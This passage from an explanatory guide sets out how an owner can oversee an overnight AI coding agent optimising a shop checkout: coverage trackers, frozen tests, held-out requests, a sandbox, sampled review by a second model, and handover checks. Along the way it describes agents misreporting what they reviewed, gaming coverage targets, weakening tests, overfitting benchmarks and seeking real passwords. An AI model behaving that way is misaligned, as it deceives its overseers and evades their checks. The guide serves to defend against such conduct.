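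Another tracker, *ambits* by joshLong145, reads Claude Code's log during the run. For each function, it shows whether the agent has seen only the name, the signature (the name with its inputs and outputs) or the full code. It also marks code as stale if the file has changed since the agent read it. In the checkout example, a tracker like this could show that the agent rearranged the payment steps after seeing only the fraud check's name.

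A tracker is most useful for disproving an agent's claim about what it has reviewed. If the agent reports that it has reviewed all the payment code but the tracker shows that it read only 40% of the lines, the report is false. Coverage of 100% shows only that every line was in the agent's context, and the agent may still have understood little of the code. A goal that demands 100% coverage could also lead the agent to print every file just to meet the target, without reviewing the contents.

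To judge the result, the owner needs measurements that the agent can't influence. Kenny freezes files so that an agent can't edit its own evaluation, and adds several rules that apply well to the checkout. Each measurement starts from the same restored data and a check that the system is healthy. If the check fails, the harness records no score, because a broken test server would otherwise look like slow code and prompt the agent to repair something that works. The agent may add a test for a failure it has found, but it may not weaken an existing test or lower a threshold.

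Kenny also insists on checking lasting effects, because a screen "can look complete while it stores nothing". A separate program, given only the information a customer would have, should use the service through its normal interface, and the harness should then inspect what changed. For the checkout, the program would fill a basket and pay with a test card, and the harness would check that the database contains exactly one order with the right total.

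Testing on new requests is just as important. The agent needs to see the benchmark to do its work, but the owner could keep a second set of 1,000 baskets outside the agent's environment and use it only at the end. If the p95 is 15 ms on the known requests and 180 ms on the new ones, the agent has improved the benchmark result but not the shop's performance. This test works only if the results don't go back to the agent. If it can try again after every failure, it can gradually fit its changes to the second set too.

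Tests that the agent writes for its own code are weaker evidence because they are based on the same interpretation of the request as the code. If the agent interprets the request as allowing the shop to confirm orders before checking for fraud, its tests will allow this too.

### The checkout run from start to handover

For the checkout, a reasonable set of checks would look like this. The amounts of time are rough estimates for a small shop.

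| When | Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The owner reads the options and a short plan, then corrects the goal text | Half an hour of measuring by the agent, ten minutes of reading | Trade-offs that neither the owner nor the agent has noticed |
| Before the start | The owner freezes the benchmark and tests, and keeps new requests aside | A few hours the first time, little afterwards | Anything that none of the measurements cover |
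| Before each risky action | A sandbox without live data or passwords, plus auto mode | Some setup and a few wrong blocks | Harmful edits inside the project |
| After each turn | A script reports changes to protected code, and simple rules detect loops | Almost nothing to run | Harm that follows no known pattern |
| Every 250 steps | Another model compares 25 random actions with the goal text | 25 short judgements | Most single errors, and any misreading that both models share |
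| When the agent reports completion | A script runs the tests, the new requests and a full purchase on a clean copy | Several minutes | Code that works but is hard to maintain |
| At the handover | The owner tries the shop, reads the main decisions and reconsiders the goal | Twenty to thirty minutes | Problems that appear only with real customers |

Before the run starts, the owner compares the goal text with what they want. The half-hour measuring run has shown that the fraud check takes 60 ms, and the owner adds that this check must stay before the order confirmation. The plan also mentions caching prices, which the owner hasn't considered before, and they decide that prices must always be current. The comparison takes ten minutes, and correcting the goal at this stage takes almost no work. No check during the night could make the decision about prices for the owner.

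The owner then saves the current version of the code, makes the benchmark and the tests read-only, and gives the agent a copy of the database with invented customers. The owner also turns the sentence about the fraud check into a test. If the owner can't write one, the agent can draft it before the run, and the owner can confirm in plain words that it fails when an order is confirmed too early.

The rules and the script check every step during the night, which costs little because they don't need a model. Getting advice from a stronger model when the rules find a loop would add less than $2 for 1,000 steps at the prices in Liu, Dehghan and colleagues' experiments. A frontier model would cost more. The advice should cover only the next step, since detailed new plans from an advisor misled agents in the same experiments.

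Sampling can reveal slower changes. Suppose the reviewing model finds nothing wrong in the samples from the first 500 steps, one doubtful action in those from the next 250, and six among the 25 sampled from the last 250. All six refine a cache, although the p95 is already at 90 ms. One doubtful action would mean little, but six out of 25 suggest that about a quarter of the recent work no longer serves the goal, and the harness should pause the run or send the agent back to the goal text. The reviewer needs the goal text, the constraints and the owner's later changes, but not the agent's justification for its actions. If it also reads that justification, it should record its own judgement first.

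Only the checks before an action have to succeed immediately. If the agent tries to delete the orders table, it deletes only invented orders. If it looks for a password to the real database, auto mode will probably block the search, and the sandbox contains no such password anyway. An action that the agent needs but can't undo, such as changing settings at the payment provider, should wait for the owner. The agent can prepare the change and then work on something else.

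When the agent reports that it has finished, the script starts from a clean copy of the project, so that it measures the version the owner would receive. The agent's report only starts this check, and the evaluator's verdict doesn't replace it. If the new requests give a p95 of 116 ms and the test purchase creates one correct order, the owner has good evidence that both sentences of the goal are met. If the p95 is 131 ms, the run continues, but the script should tell the agent only that the goal isn't met, not which baskets were slow.

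At handover, the owner can start with the protected code, the actions that the checks flagged, and the agent's list of its decisions and the alternatives it rejected, rather than reading thirty changed files in order. Because the agent writes this list itself, the owner should compare two or three entries with the code or ask a programmer to do so. The owner then tests the result by buying something on an ordinary phone.

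At this point the owner may notice that the payment page is fast but still asks for the address twice. The agent did what the goal text required, and the checks passed correctly. The owner set the goal because customers were abandoning the page, and only now sees that the repeated address request may explain this better than slow code. The next standing goal should probably be about the form.

The owner can also release the faster version to a tenth of the customers for a week and compare the share who complete their payment with the share among everyone else. This is the slowest and most expensive check, and a small shop may have too few customers for a clear answer. It also exposes real customers to any remaining errors, so it should come after the other checks. But it measures what the owner wanted when they typed the goal, which no benchmark available to the agent overnight could do.
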